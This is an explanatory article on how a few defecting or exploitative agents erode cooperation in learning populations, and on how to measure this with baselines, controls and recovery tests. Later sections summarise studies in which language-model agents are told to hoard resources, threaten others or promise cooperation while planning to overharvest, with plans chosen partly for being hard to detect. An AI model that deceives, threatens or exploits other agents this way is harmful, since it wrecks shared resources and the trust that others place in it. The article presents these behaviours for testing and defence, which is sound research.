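# How a Few Defecting or Exploitative Agents Degrade Cooperation in Learning Populations, and How to Test and Defend Against It

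## What a few defectors can do to a cooperating group

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by not cooperating, yet all of them do better if all cooperate. For example, a farmer who skips maintenance on a shared irrigation channel still gets water, but if every farmer skips it, the channel silts up. Economists, biologists and psychologists have long studied social dilemmas in people and animals, and computer scientists now study them in populations of artificial agents too. Some of these agents are reinforcement learners, which try actions and come to favour those that brought reward, and others are language models that act on written instructions.

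A population of learning agents may cooperate well as long as its members all behave similarly, but cooperation can degrade when someone adds a few agents that always defect, deceive or exploit. The *resident agents* are the original members, whose cooperation is being studied, and the *hostile agents* are the added ones, whatever their motive. The simplest hostile agent is a *fixed defector*, which defects in every round and never learns.

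The damage a few defectors can do to a cooperating group varies a great deal. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004), in *The nature of human altruism*, concluded that, depending on the environment, a few egoists can induce a large number of altruists to defect, or a minority of altruists can force a selfish majority to cooperate. They were writing about people, and the same may not be true of software.

### The dilemma as a game

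In the prisoner's dilemma, the smallest social dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S (the sucker's payoff). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list the conditions that make a two-player game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and an even mix of exploiting and being exploited (2R > T + S). Players must also have a motive to defect, either greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both.

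In the prisoner's dilemma, a player may defect out of greed, to exploit a cooperator, or out of fear of being exploited. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who faces a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and a player who faces a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection gives the higher payoff either way, so two players who follow that reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3. In a related game, the Stag Hunt, fear is the only reason to defect. Mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and exploiting a cooperator gives only 3, but a lone cooperator still gets 0 while two defectors get 1 each.

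For larger groups the standard model is the public goods game. Each of n players starts with z tokens and puts some number g of them into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, writes player i's payoff as

πᵢ = z − gᵢ + (a/n)(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ), with a > 1 and a/n < 1.

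Each token a player puts in the pot makes the group richer because a is greater than 1, but it makes that player poorer because a/n is less than 1.

Ten players have 10 tokens each, and whatever they contribute to a shared pot is tripled and split equally among all ten. If everyone contributes everything, the pot of 100 becomes 300 and each player gets 30. If one player keeps its tokens, the pot of 90 becomes 270 and each player gets 27, but the defector also has its original 10, for a total of 37. If nobody contributes, everyone stays at 10.

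### Cooperation as something an agent has to learn

In both games a player defects by making a single move. Outside the laboratory, defecting usually takes a long string of actions, and an agent may have to learn how to do it. Leibo and colleagues therefore introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game over many time steps in which cooperation and defection are properties of a whole policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions from its observations). To check whether a game qualifies, researchers take one set of policies they count as cooperative and another they count as defecting, play them against each other many times, and average the rewards. The averages are the values of R, P, S and T, and the game is a sequential social dilemma if they satisfy the inequalities above.

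Leibo and colleagues studied two games in which cooperation is a matter of degree, so they had to decide what counted as defection. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other from play. The researchers treated frequent firing as defection. After 40 million training steps, agents had become highly aggressive where apples were scarce or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less so where apples were plentiful. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together than alone. Both games can have prisoner's dilemma payoffs, but a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering, where aiming at a rival is the hard skill, and more cooperative in Wolfpack, where hunting together is the hard skill. A payoff table alone therefore does not show how easily a population will turn to defection.

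*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extends the definition to any number of agents using a Schelling diagram, which plots one player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting against the number of other players who cooperate. In the ten-player game above, if k others contribute, a contributor earns 3(k + 1) and a defector earns 10 + 3k. Defecting therefore earns 7 more however many others cooperate. In more complex games, this gap can widen, shrink or change sign as cooperators drop out.

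The two test games each had five agents. Cleanup is a public goods dilemma in which apples grow only if agents leave the apple field to clear waste from an aquifer. Harvest is a commons dilemma in which apples regrow faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. Standard learners that maximised only their own reward failed to reach a good outcome in either game, even without a planted defector.

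### How one defector harms the rest

*Direct harm* is the loss that hostile agents' actions cause residents while the residents' own behaviour stays the same. In the ten-player game, a single defector gains 7 and lowers each of the nine contributors' payoffs by 3, a total loss of 27. This harm grows linearly with the number of defectors in a public goods game, so a second defector lowers each remaining contributor's payoff by another 3, to 24. The harm can be worse in a commons like Harvest, because an agent that picks the last apples in a patch also stops any more from growing there.

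The other three routes lead to *induced harm*, the further loss that arises because residents themselves stop cooperating.

**Conditional cooperators withdraw.** A conditional cooperator is an agent that cooperates as long as enough of the others do. Gächter reports an experiment in which more than half the subjects fitted this description, and notes that such people stop cooperating once they experience free riding. Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agents in Public Goods Experiments*, describe how this withdrawal can reinforce itself. Reciprocators start by contributing, but free riders pull down the average contribution. When reciprocators see this average and match it, they lower it further.

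Suppose that in the ten-player game, nine residents start by giving everything, and then each gives the average of what the other nine players gave in the previous round. The tenth player always defects, giving nothing. Each resident therefore averages eight equal contributions and one zero, so the residents' contributions shrink to 8/9 of their previous level every round. This example illustrates the mechanism and is not a finding about any real population.

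| Population of ten | Resident's contribution after ten updates | Resident's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 residents | 10.0 (100%) | 30.0 | none present |
| 9 residents, 1 defector | 3.1 (31%) | 15.2 | 18.3 |
| 8 residents, 2 defectors | 0.8 (8%) | 11.1 | 11.9 |
| 8 residents, 1 defector, 1 steadfast contributor | 5.4 (54%) | 20.6 | 26.0 |

With one defector, a resident's payoff falls from 30 to 27 at once and then to about 15. Direct harm accounts for 3 of the lost points and induced harm for nearly 12. After three updates, the defector also earns less than the 30 it would have had in a fully cooperating group, but a fixed defector keeps defecting anyway.

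The last row includes a steadfast contributor, which always gives all 10 tokens. Contributions then settle at half instead of falling to zero. With s steadfast contributors and d defectors, the matching residents end up at the fraction s/(s + d) of full contribution, and the size of the group affects only how quickly they get there. With one defector among a hundred players and no steadfast contributors, contributions are still at 90% after ten updates, so the population would look nearly unharmed in a short test even though contributions are heading for zero. Once contributions have settled at half, the steadfast player earns the least, at 15, while the matching residents earn 20 and the defector earns 25.

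Real conditional cooperators do not follow the rule this neatly. *When Lone Wolf Defectors Undermine the Power of the Opt-Out Default* reports that 62% of people are conditional cooperators and that they give proportionally less than the group average. If each resident gave only 90% of what the others gave, contributions among ten residents would fall to 35% after ten updates even without a defector, close to what one defector does to perfect matchers. People can also be more forgiving than the rule. Burlando and Guala happened to form one group from three reciprocators and a free rider, and it kept up a decent level of cooperation, although strict matching would have wiped out its contributions.

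Withdrawal is so damaging in a public goods game because players cannot exclude only the defector from the shared pot. A resident who responds to the defector by giving less also gives less to the eight others, who did nothing wrong. When agents meet in pairs, a resident can refuse to cooperate with the defector and still cooperate with everyone else.

**Learners find that cooperation now pays less.** An agent need not react to other agents' behaviour at all in order to stop cooperating. It may only track its own rewards. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward follows from taking action a in situation s, and after each round updates it:

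Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [Π + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here Π is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ sets how much future reward counts. A defector in the group lowers Π when the agent cooperates. This reduces the agent's estimate for cooperating, and if it falls below the estimate for defecting, the agent switches to defecting.

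The Stag Hunt shows when that happens. Suppose ten agents meet in random pairs and cannot tell their partners apart. If all cooperate, cooperating earns 4 and defecting would earn 3. With one fixed defector, a resident meets a cooperator eight times in nine, so cooperating earns 3.56 on average and defecting would earn 2.78. Cooperating still earns more, but by a smaller margin. With four fixed defectors, the averages are 2.22 for cooperating and 2.11 for defecting. If one resident then defects by mistake, defecting becomes the better choice for all the other residents.

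In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of agents that follow the gradient of their own payoff typically converge to mutual defection without any outside push, according to *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026). The paper also finds that variation in learning speed within a population can determine whether cooperation survives, because slow learners hold on to reciprocal strategies while the others lose theirs. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, report that two Q-learners do reach high cooperation if they keep much of their past experience (a low α) and weigh the future heavily (a high γ). In the games Leibo and colleagues studied, however, far-sighted agents defected more readily. In Gathering, this is likely because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. These results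 don't contradict each other, since the games differ, but they show that a conclusion about one learner in one game may not hold for others.

Once an agent's policy has shifted toward defection, it may not shift back. *The stability of conditional cooperation* (Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral, 2020) found that, in people, a significant fraction of reciprocal cooperators became unconditional defectors over repeated play, while the reverse was rare. If artificial learners behave similarly, removing the defector will not by itself restore cooperation.

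**Others copy the higher earner.** In many models, agents look at what their neighbours earn and copy whoever earns most. Suppose contributors each earn 27 and one defector earns 37. If one contributor copies the defector, both defectors earn 34 and the remaining contributors earn 24. Defectors still earn 10 more than contributors after each switch, so contributors keep having a reason to copy them until everyone defects and earns 10. This only works if agents can see what others earn, and Zheng and colleagues point out that people often see what others do without seeing what they earn from it.

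In populations of artificial agents, the designer may build in the copying. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had language-model agents play a donation game over ten generations. The higher-scoring half of each generation survived, and new agents formed their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose only weakly among those built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, and gave way to mutual defection among those built on GPT-4o. These models are old, each population used only one of them, and the experiment included no planted defectors. Vallinder and Hughes, and later *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), also caution that strategies might drift in one direction each time an agent rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive. So the experiment shows that cooperation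 can rise or collapse under selection, but not that copying a successful defector caused the collapse.

### Will it hold?

Withdrawal, relearning and copying can all happen at once, and each produces the same decline in cooperation. The cause is disputed even in people, whom researchers have studied for decades. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, found that contributions fell faster when players saw their own earnings than when they saw only what their groupmates gave. The cause matters for preventing the decline because a few steadfast contributors can sustain cooperation among agents that match what others give, but not among learners that respond only to their own rewards in a game where contributing always lowers the contributor's own reward.

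Good behaviour before hostile agents arrive is poor evidence of how a group will respond to them. Ten agents that match one another's contributions and ten that contribute unconditionally both earn 30 a round indefinitely, and an observer could not tell the two groups apart. If one defector joins, the first group's earnings fall towards 10, while the second group's stay at 27 but the defector can keep exploiting it. Neither response is ideal. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls for agents that reciprocate with like-minded partners and still resist exploitation by others. Anyone who has to run or approve such a population needs to know whether it will keep cooperating when hostile agents get in and, if not, what would make it do so.

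## Setting up the test and measuring the harm

To test whether a group keeps cooperating when it contains hostile agents, an experimenter runs the group with and without them and compares the results. The answer depends on the setup, starting with which game the agents play.

### The game

Agents that sustain cooperation in one social dilemma may fail in another. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play variants of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules, such as which tools remove which kind of waste. In one experiment, five agents, each built on a different model, played together. In the Cleanup variant, the agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning the river though two of the others nearly stopped, and the mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude team. In the Harvest variant, the Claude agent soon stopped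 leaving apples to regrow, and the mixed team stripped the orchard as quickly as the single-model teams built on the other four models.

In a public goods game, one agent can clean a river for everyone, but in a commons, other agents can take any apples it leaves on a tree. Guo and colleagues planted no hostile agents, and Claude was alone among four less cooperative players, so their result does not show how a cooperative majority would cope with a few defectors. It does suggest that passing a test in a public goods game is weak evidence of how agents will do in a commons. The test game should match the real task in whether one cooperator can make up for a defector and whether a damaged resource can recover. The residents must also cooperate in that game before the test begins, because defectors can do little further harm to a group that already defects.

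### Frozen or learning residents

*Frozen residents* are residents whose learned policies stay fixed during the test. They can still react to other agents, because a policy may be a rule such as "clean only while others clean". A test with frozen residents can therefore show conditional cooperators withdrawing, but not learners discovering that cooperation now brings less reward. If the agents will keep learning once they are in use, testing frozen copies may make them look safer than they are. Freezing lets the experimenter test the identical population against many hostile groups, whereas learning residents change during every test, so each condition needs a fresh copy of them.

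This distinction is less clear for language-model agents, because their weights stay fixed but those that keep notes can change their behaviour from one game to the next. Guo and colleagues let each agent play five trials on the same map and carry a short list of lessons forward. In teams made up only of Claude agents, the orchard lasted longest in the second trial and died sooner in later ones. From the third trial on, almost all of these agents noted that saving apples was not worthwhile because others took them. A single trial would not have shown this decline, so an agent with lasting notes should be treated as a learner.

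The experimenter must also decide whether residents meet hostile agents during training or only in the test. Adding hostile agents only in the test shows whether existing cooperation survives them. Including them from the start of training shows whether cooperation can form while they are present, and residents may learn defences. Those defences may work only against the agents the residents trained with, so the test still needs some hostile agents that the residents have never met.

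### The Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned this last idea into a standard protocol. Researchers train a population in a game for as long as they like, then freeze it and replace some of the players with background agents it has never encountered. The score is the average return (total reward over an episode) of the tested agents only. In *resident* mode, the tested agents outnumber the background agents, which shows whether a cooperating group can withstand a hostile minority. In *visitor* mode, the background agents are the majority.

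The background agents are reinforcement learners too, but their designers rewarded them for particular behaviours, such as defecting. For more complex behaviour, a short script switches between several trained skills. The designers then watched each candidate for 10 to 30 episodes and rejected any that did not behave as intended.

In one hostile scenario of Clean Up, Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, four residents share the game with three free riders that eat apples and never clean. In another scenario, eight players in a prisoner's dilemma walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two players meet, the tokens each has collected determine its move. Six of the players are residents, and the other two are background agents that mostly collect "defect" tokens. Each player keeps one colour throughout an episode, so residents could learn to avoid the two defectors and cooperate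 with one another.

Leibo and colleagues trained populations with three reinforcement learning algorithms (A3C, OPRE and V-MPO). Each algorithm had a selfish version, in which agents learned from their own reward, and a prosocial version, in which they learned from reward shared among all players. In Clean Up, the selfish populations never learned to clean, so they scored 0.0 both on their own and with the free riders. The prosocial populations' scores fell with the free riders, from 188.6 to 28.4 for V-MPO, from 72.8 to 18.7 for OPRE, and from 36.9 to 3.5 for A3C.

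The prisoner's dilemma scores follow the same pattern. The table also gives the scores from a scenario in which the two strangers cooperate.

| Population | Residents only | Two cooperating strangers | Two defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, prosocial | 20.0 | 13.7 | 6.3 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 22.8 | 11.9 | 6.6 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 18.6 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
| A3C, selfish | 7.1 | 10.7 | 7.4 |
| OPRE, selfish | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
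| V-MPO, selfish | 7.3 | 10.8 | 7.0 |

Without defectors, the prosocial populations earned more than twice as much as the selfish ones, but with two defectors present they did slightly worse. In an open version of Harvest with sixteen players, the prosocial V-MPO population's score fell from 65.7 to 24.5 when greedy, aggressive agents took two of the seats, and to 13.4 when they took six. The selfish V-MPO population stayed at about 16 throughout.

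These scores are mainly of historical interest because they come from a single training run per algorithm and game, and the agents are far simpler than current ones. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) used three runs and found a different ranking. A3C, under a new name, rose from last place to first, and they attribute this mainly to an added step that rescales rewards.

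Both teams also trained selfish agents directly in the hostile scenarios to estimate the best achievable score. In Clean Up with three free riders, the 2021 team's agents scored 0.0, and Agapiou and colleagues' agents did no better than random. But selfish A3C agents also scored 0.0 in Clean Up without free riders, so the free riders may not have caused these results.

### The baseline

Much of the drop from 188.6 to 28.4 in Clean Up could come from breaking up a division of labour, rather than from the three free riders. In training, all seven members of the population played in every episode. In the test, the experimenters drew each of the four residents at random from those seven, with replacement. If a single member had learned to do all the cleaning, it would have been missing from (6/7)⁴, or 54%, of the test episodes. Leibo and colleagues also ran a check in which copies of one member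 filled all seven seats, and prosocial V-MPO scored only 13.5 even without free riders. A fairer baseline would draw all seven players in the same random way.

Learning conditions can also destroy cooperation without any hostile agent. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed 900 agents on a grid, where each played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents shared one neural network, which chose each agent's action based on the last moves of that agent and its neighbours. In the notation used earlier, the payoffs were R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + D and S = −D, so a larger D raises the payoff for exploiting a cooperator and lowers the payoff for being exploited.

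The agents explored by choosing actions with probability

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where Q is the estimated value of an action and the sum runs over both actions. A high temperature τ makes the choice nearly random, and a low one makes the agent pick whichever action it values more. Weng and Lee lowered τ gradually over 95,000 training steps. Then they switched learning off and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at the same low temperature in every run.

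Populations that explored more during training cooperated less afterwards, and when the payoffs were harsher, less exploration was enough to reduce cooperation. The estimated values of cooperating and defecting moved closer together until they were nearly equal. Cooperation fell much less when the agents could also see the current temperature and how far training had progressed. In a small-world network, where a few links connect distant agents, cooperation was low at every level of exploration.

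An experimenter who planted defectors in one of these populations and found little cooperation could easily have wrongly blamed the defectors. To avoid this mistake, the baseline needs the same number of players, payoffs, network, exploration schedule and length of training as the hostile condition. It should also run for as long, because cooperation may decay on its own, as it did in the Claude teams' orchards.

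### What to measure

**Cooperation rate.** Weng and Lee measured cooperation as the fraction of all agents that cooperated at each step. Once hostile agents join, the count should include residents only:

c(t) = (1/|R|) Σ cᵢ(t), summed over the residents i in R,

where |R| is the number of residents and cᵢ(t) is 1 if resident i cooperates at time t and 0 if it defects. Otherwise the rate falls even when no resident changes its behaviour. With four residents and three free riders, it would read 57% if every resident cooperated all the time. The experimenter should also count only moments when a resident had the chance to cooperate, since an agent cannot clean a river that is already clean.

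The residents' average return shows how much they lose but not why. If the six OPRE residents in the prisoner's dilemma had kept cooperating, met all players equally often and earned nothing from defectors, each would have scored about 16.3. That is 5/7 of 22.8, since five of each resident's seven possible partners are residents. The actual score was 6.6. The residents may have started to defect, or the defectors may have forced more than their share of encounters. Only the cooperation rate could help distinguish these explanations.

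A high return doesn't prove cooperation either. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed a contest in which 23 teams submitted populations for 51 held-out Melting Pot scenarios. They used labels of the cooperative skills each scenario required to estimate how likely each entry was to do well when a scenario required a given skill and when it required none. The top entries stood out mainly in scenarios that required none of these skills, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity or at following conventions. According to the contest's organisers, the winner used a hand-written policy tailored to each game. The skill estimates are rough because some skills mattered in only a few scenarios and Tešić and colleagues kept seven of the original sixteen labels.

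Scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 can understate the harm. Melting Pot sets 1 at the best score any tested agent achieved in a scenario. In Clean Up with free riders, that was prosocial V-MPO's 28.4, so a population that had lost 85% of its return would still score 1. Reporting the raw return next to the baseline avoids this problem.

**Survival time of a resource.** In a commons, the time of collapse can be more informative than the total harvest, since greedy agents may collect a lot before the resource dies. Guo and colleagues recorded the step at which an agent ate the last apple in the orchard, and no team kept the orchard alive for the full 400-step trial. The same measure suits GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource and researchers can add one uncooperative agent. If some runs end with the resource still alive, its survival time in those runs is unknown,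 and the experimenter should report the number of such runs instead of recording the last step as the time of collapse.

**Inequality.** The average can also hide a cost that falls on one resident. When the Claude agent cleaned for the mixed team, its own return dropped far below what it earned among other Claude agents, and the models that cleaned least gained the most. The usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which for m residents with returns r₁ to rₘ is

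G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2m Σᵢ rᵢ).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all returns are equal and approaches 1 when one agent in a large group gets everything. A group in which everyone defects can score 0, so a low coefficient means little unless returns are high.

Guo and colleagues also measured how evenly agents shared the cleaning. If sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning, the effective number of cleaners is 1/Σsᵢ². Five agents who clean equally count as 5, but if one does 60% of the cleaning and the other four do 10% each, the effective number is 2.5. It fell over the five trials for nearly every model. In teams built on Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B, total cleaning stayed high, so the drop reflected a division of labor. Teams built on GPT-6-Sol and several other models cleaned less and earned less, which suggests free riding.

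### Splitting the harm

In the ten-player game from the previous section, one defector lowered each resident's return by 3 points through direct harm and, after ten updates, by another 11.8 through induced harm. To separate the two, the experimenter needs three measurements of the residents' return: before the defector joins (30), with the defector present but the residents' behaviour unchanged (27), and after ten updates (15.2).

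The direct harm is the defector's share of the pot. Without a tenth player, the nine contributors would still earn 30 tokens each, because their 90 tokens become 270, which they split nine ways. The defector takes 27 of those 270 tokens, which lowers each contributor's earnings by 3.

The order of subtraction affects how much harm appears to be direct. If the experimenter starts from the residents' reduced contributions, about 3.1 tokens each, and removes the defector, each resident's payoff rises only from 15.2 to 16.2. The defector then seems to cause less than 1 point of direct harm, but it takes less only because there is less in the pot. The experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring direct harm while residents still cooperate fully. The split between direct and induced harm also changes over time. After one update, the induced harm is only 1.9, so a short test would find mostly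 direct harm.

In a game like Clean Up, the experimenter cannot get the middle number by replaying the residents' recorded moves, since a resident might walk to an apple that a free rider has already eaten. The experimenter can instead use a scripted agent that cooperates as much as the residents did in the baseline, whatever the others do. Comparing residents that keep learning with frozen copies of them measures only the harm from relearning, which is the difference between the two groups if the learning residents do worse. Withdrawal affects both groups, because a frozen conditional cooperator still reacts to what others do.

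### Two controls

Residents might stop cooperating because an agent defected on them, or only because they became poorer. To tell these apart, the experimenter can run a condition without hostile agents in which an outside shock removes the same amount of resource. In the ten-player game, this condition would have nine residents and a leak that drains a tenth of the multiplied pot. If all nine contribute everything, the leak reduces the pot from 270 to 243 and each resident gets 27, the same as with a defector. Residents' payoffs also match at every other level of contribution.

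Conditional cooperators would see eight others still giving everything, so they would keep giving and earning 27. With a real defector, their earnings fall to 15.2. Agents that track only their own rewards would respond in the same way to the leak and to the defector, because both give them the same rewards. The control can therefore show whether agents are responding to others' contributions or to their own rewards, which affects which defence is worth trying. In a game like Harvest, the experimenter can create this control by recording when and where the hostile agents took apples, then deleting apples at the same times and places.

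The other control replaces each hostile agent with a neutral newcomer, an unfamiliar agent that cooperates about as much as a typical resident. If cooperation also falls here, the residents have trouble with strangers in general. Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma with two cooperating strangers comes close to this control. Prosocial OPRE lost 16.2 points with two defectors and 10.9 with two cooperators. Across the three prosocial algorithms, the loss with cooperating strangers was 39% to 67% of the loss with defectors. Drawing residents at random is unlikely to have caused these losses, because copies of a single member scored almost as well as the full population in this game.

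However, the cooperating strangers were not quite neutral, because Leibo and colleagues designed the scenario so that residents could gain by exploiting them. The selfish populations' scores did rise, from about 7 to nearly 11. Strangers are not always a problem. In Clean Up, prosocial V-MPO scored 250.5 with one newcomer that cleaned as long as somebody else did, compared with 188.6 alone.

### The recovery test

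Some damage remains after the hostile agents are gone. To test for this, the experimenter removes the hostile agents partway through, lets the residents continue, and compares these residents with a group that never met a hostile agent. A Melting Pot scenario keeps the same players for the whole episode, so the experimenter would have to add the phase without hostile agents.

In the ten-player game, removing the defector after ten updates leaves nine residents who each give about 3.1 tokens. Because they match one another, they stay at that level indefinitely and earn 16.2 instead of 30. Replacing the defector with a new resident that starts at 10 tokens and then matches the others raises contributions only to about 3.8.

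A single steadfast contributor changes this outcome. In the group with eight matching residents, one defector and one steadfast contributor, the matchers each give 5.4 tokens after ten updates. Once the defector leaves, each update closes an eighth of the remaining gap to the full contribution of 10 tokens. Ten updates later the matchers each give 8.8 tokens, and their contributions are still rising towards 10. Real groups may follow neither path exactly, but two groups that looked alike before the attack could differ greatly in how well they recover.

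The residents must keep whatever they learned or remembered while the hostile agents were present. If the experimenter resets their memory or deletes their notes, frozen residents will seem to recover immediately. Learning residents should go on learning at the same rate as before. Useful measures of recovery are the time taken to regain, say, 90% of the baseline cooperation rate and the share of runs that never reach that level.

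### How many independent runs

An independent run starts with a newly trained population, or a new set of language-model agents that share no history. Running many episodes with the same trained population measures its behavior precisely, but doesn't show whether another trained population would behave the same way. The number of independent runs varies widely between studies. Leibo and colleagues trained one population per algorithm and game, Guo and colleagues used three random seeds, and Weng and Lee used 30 for each setting.

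Three runs are too few to establish even the direction of an effect. Suppose an experimenter tests three populations, each with and without hostile agents, and cooperation is lower with hostile agents in all three. If hostile agents had no effect, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time. With six populations, the probability of all six changing in the same direction drops to 3%.

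Estimating a moderate effect takes more. A standard approximation for comparing two separate sets of runs is

n ≈ 16 (σ/δ)²,

where n is the number of runs in each condition, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and δ is the smallest drop worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting such a drop at the usual 5% significance level. If cooperation rates vary between runs by 20 percentage points, detecting a 20-point drop takes about 16 runs per condition, and detecting a 10-point drop takes about 64. Testing the same populations in both conditions usually reduces the number.

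Averages can also hide a rare collapse. If one population in ten collapses when hostile agents join, there is a 73% chance that three runs will show no collapse, and a 4% chance that 30 runs will show none. The risk of collapse often matters more than the average to someone who has to approve a population. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one population in twenty would collapse, an experimenter needs 59 runs without a collapse.

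## Choosing the hostile agents

A group that withstands one kind of hostile agent may fail against another. A fixed defector reveals itself in the first round, so residents that can withhold help from it may cope easily, yet they may keep trusting an agent that promises restraint and then takes more than its share. An *adaptive exploiter* is even harder to resist, because it changes its behaviour in response to the residents to gain from them or harm them. It makes sense to start with a fixed defector and add abilities one at a time, so that if the group fails, the experimenter knows which ability was enough to break it.

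### Fixed defectors

A fixed defector behaves the same way towards every population, so any difference in outcome between two populations comes from the residents. The experimenter can also work out in advance the direct harm it will do. Both advantages disappear if the residents can talk the agent into cooperating, as happened in GovSim, the resource-sharing simulation.

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five language-model agents fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, then all catches become public and the agents discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses permanently. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other scenarios, a shared pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

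In an experiment by Piatti and colleagues, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before a fifth joined them. The newcomer knew nothing about those months and was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The resource lasted 6.6 months on average, compared with 9.3 months in ordinary groups, and the average agent's total harvest fell from 66.0 to 34.8 units. In one run, however, the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after discussions with the residents.

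A language model with selfish instructions is therefore not a fixed defector. An experimenter who needs one can script the harvests and let a language model write only the messages.

### Agents that sound cooperative

A hostile agent that can talk has many ways to take more than its share. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) compares six of them in GovSim, with one uncooperative agent in each group of four. The table lists the behaviours by how quickly the fishery collapsed when all four agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini.

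| Behaviour | What the uncooperative agent does | Survival of the fishery |
|---|---|---|
| First-mover advantage | Claims a large share early, so that the others must settle for less | Shortest |
| Greedy exploitation | Takes more than its fair share | Shortest |
| Threat | Demands a large share and threatens to ruin the resource if anyone objects | Intermediate |
| Panic buying | Overharvests early for fear that others will do so first | Intermediate |
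| Strategic deception | Promises to cooperate while planning to take more | Long |
| Punishment | Cooperates until someone exceeds a limit, then overharvests | Longest |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues define greed as something an agent often hides behind polite language, but they instructed their greedy agents to be open about it. Open greed destroyed the fishery faster than deception did. Deception may still be at least as dangerous, because a slower decline gives residents less reason to suspect anyone. The 2026 version of the paper adds a test of defences based on language models, which detected some of the uncooperative behaviours but largely missed others.

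The punishing agent is hardly hostile until a resident provokes it. In a sample plan, it takes 6 to 8 units a round for six rounds, then 40 a round for the rest of the game because one resident took 15. Including it in a test shows whether a single lapse by a resident can cause the group to collapse.

To make the agents behave consistently, Kulshreshtha and colleagues had a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write five plans for the whole game. The model discarded plans that broke the rules or did not fit the intended behaviour, and scored the rest on payoff, persuasiveness, how closely they matched the behaviour and how hard they were to detect. The uncooperative agent followed the best plan, which the model revised after every round based on the conversation. Human raters found the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs.

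This preparation made the agents more destructive. On a combined "system health" score from 0 to 100, groups scored 51.1 when the uncooperative agent followed a single plan that nobody had checked or revised, and 16.1 when it used the full method. The size of that gap is uncertain because at least one reported score doesn't match the published formula. For GPT-4.1-mini groups averaged over all six behaviours, the reported score is 16.6, but applying the formula to the published survival, harvest, inequality and overuse figures gives about 44. If the order of the scores is still right, an experimenter who only tells a model to be greedy may overestimate how robust the residents are.

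Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran the comparison with six models. In the next table, the uncooperative figures are averages over the six behaviours, and overuse is the percentage of harvests that exceeded the sustainable level.

| Model | Rounds survived, all cooperative | Rounds survived, one uncooperative | Overuse, all cooperative | Overuse, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 0% | 17% |
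| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 0% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 8% | 63% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 34% | 77% |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 24% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 43% | 80% |

Kulshreshtha and colleagues write in their abstract that cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, surviving all 12 rounds without any overuse. That is true only of the two GPT models. Without any uncooperative member, groups built on Llama-3.3-70B lasted all 12 rounds in just 20% of runs, and groups built on Mistral-7B never did. The Mistral-7B fishery was gone after one round with or without an uncooperative agent, so its survival time cannot show any effect of that agent. For Mistral-Large, survival was about two rounds shorter with the uncooperative agent, a difference smaller than the variation within each condition.

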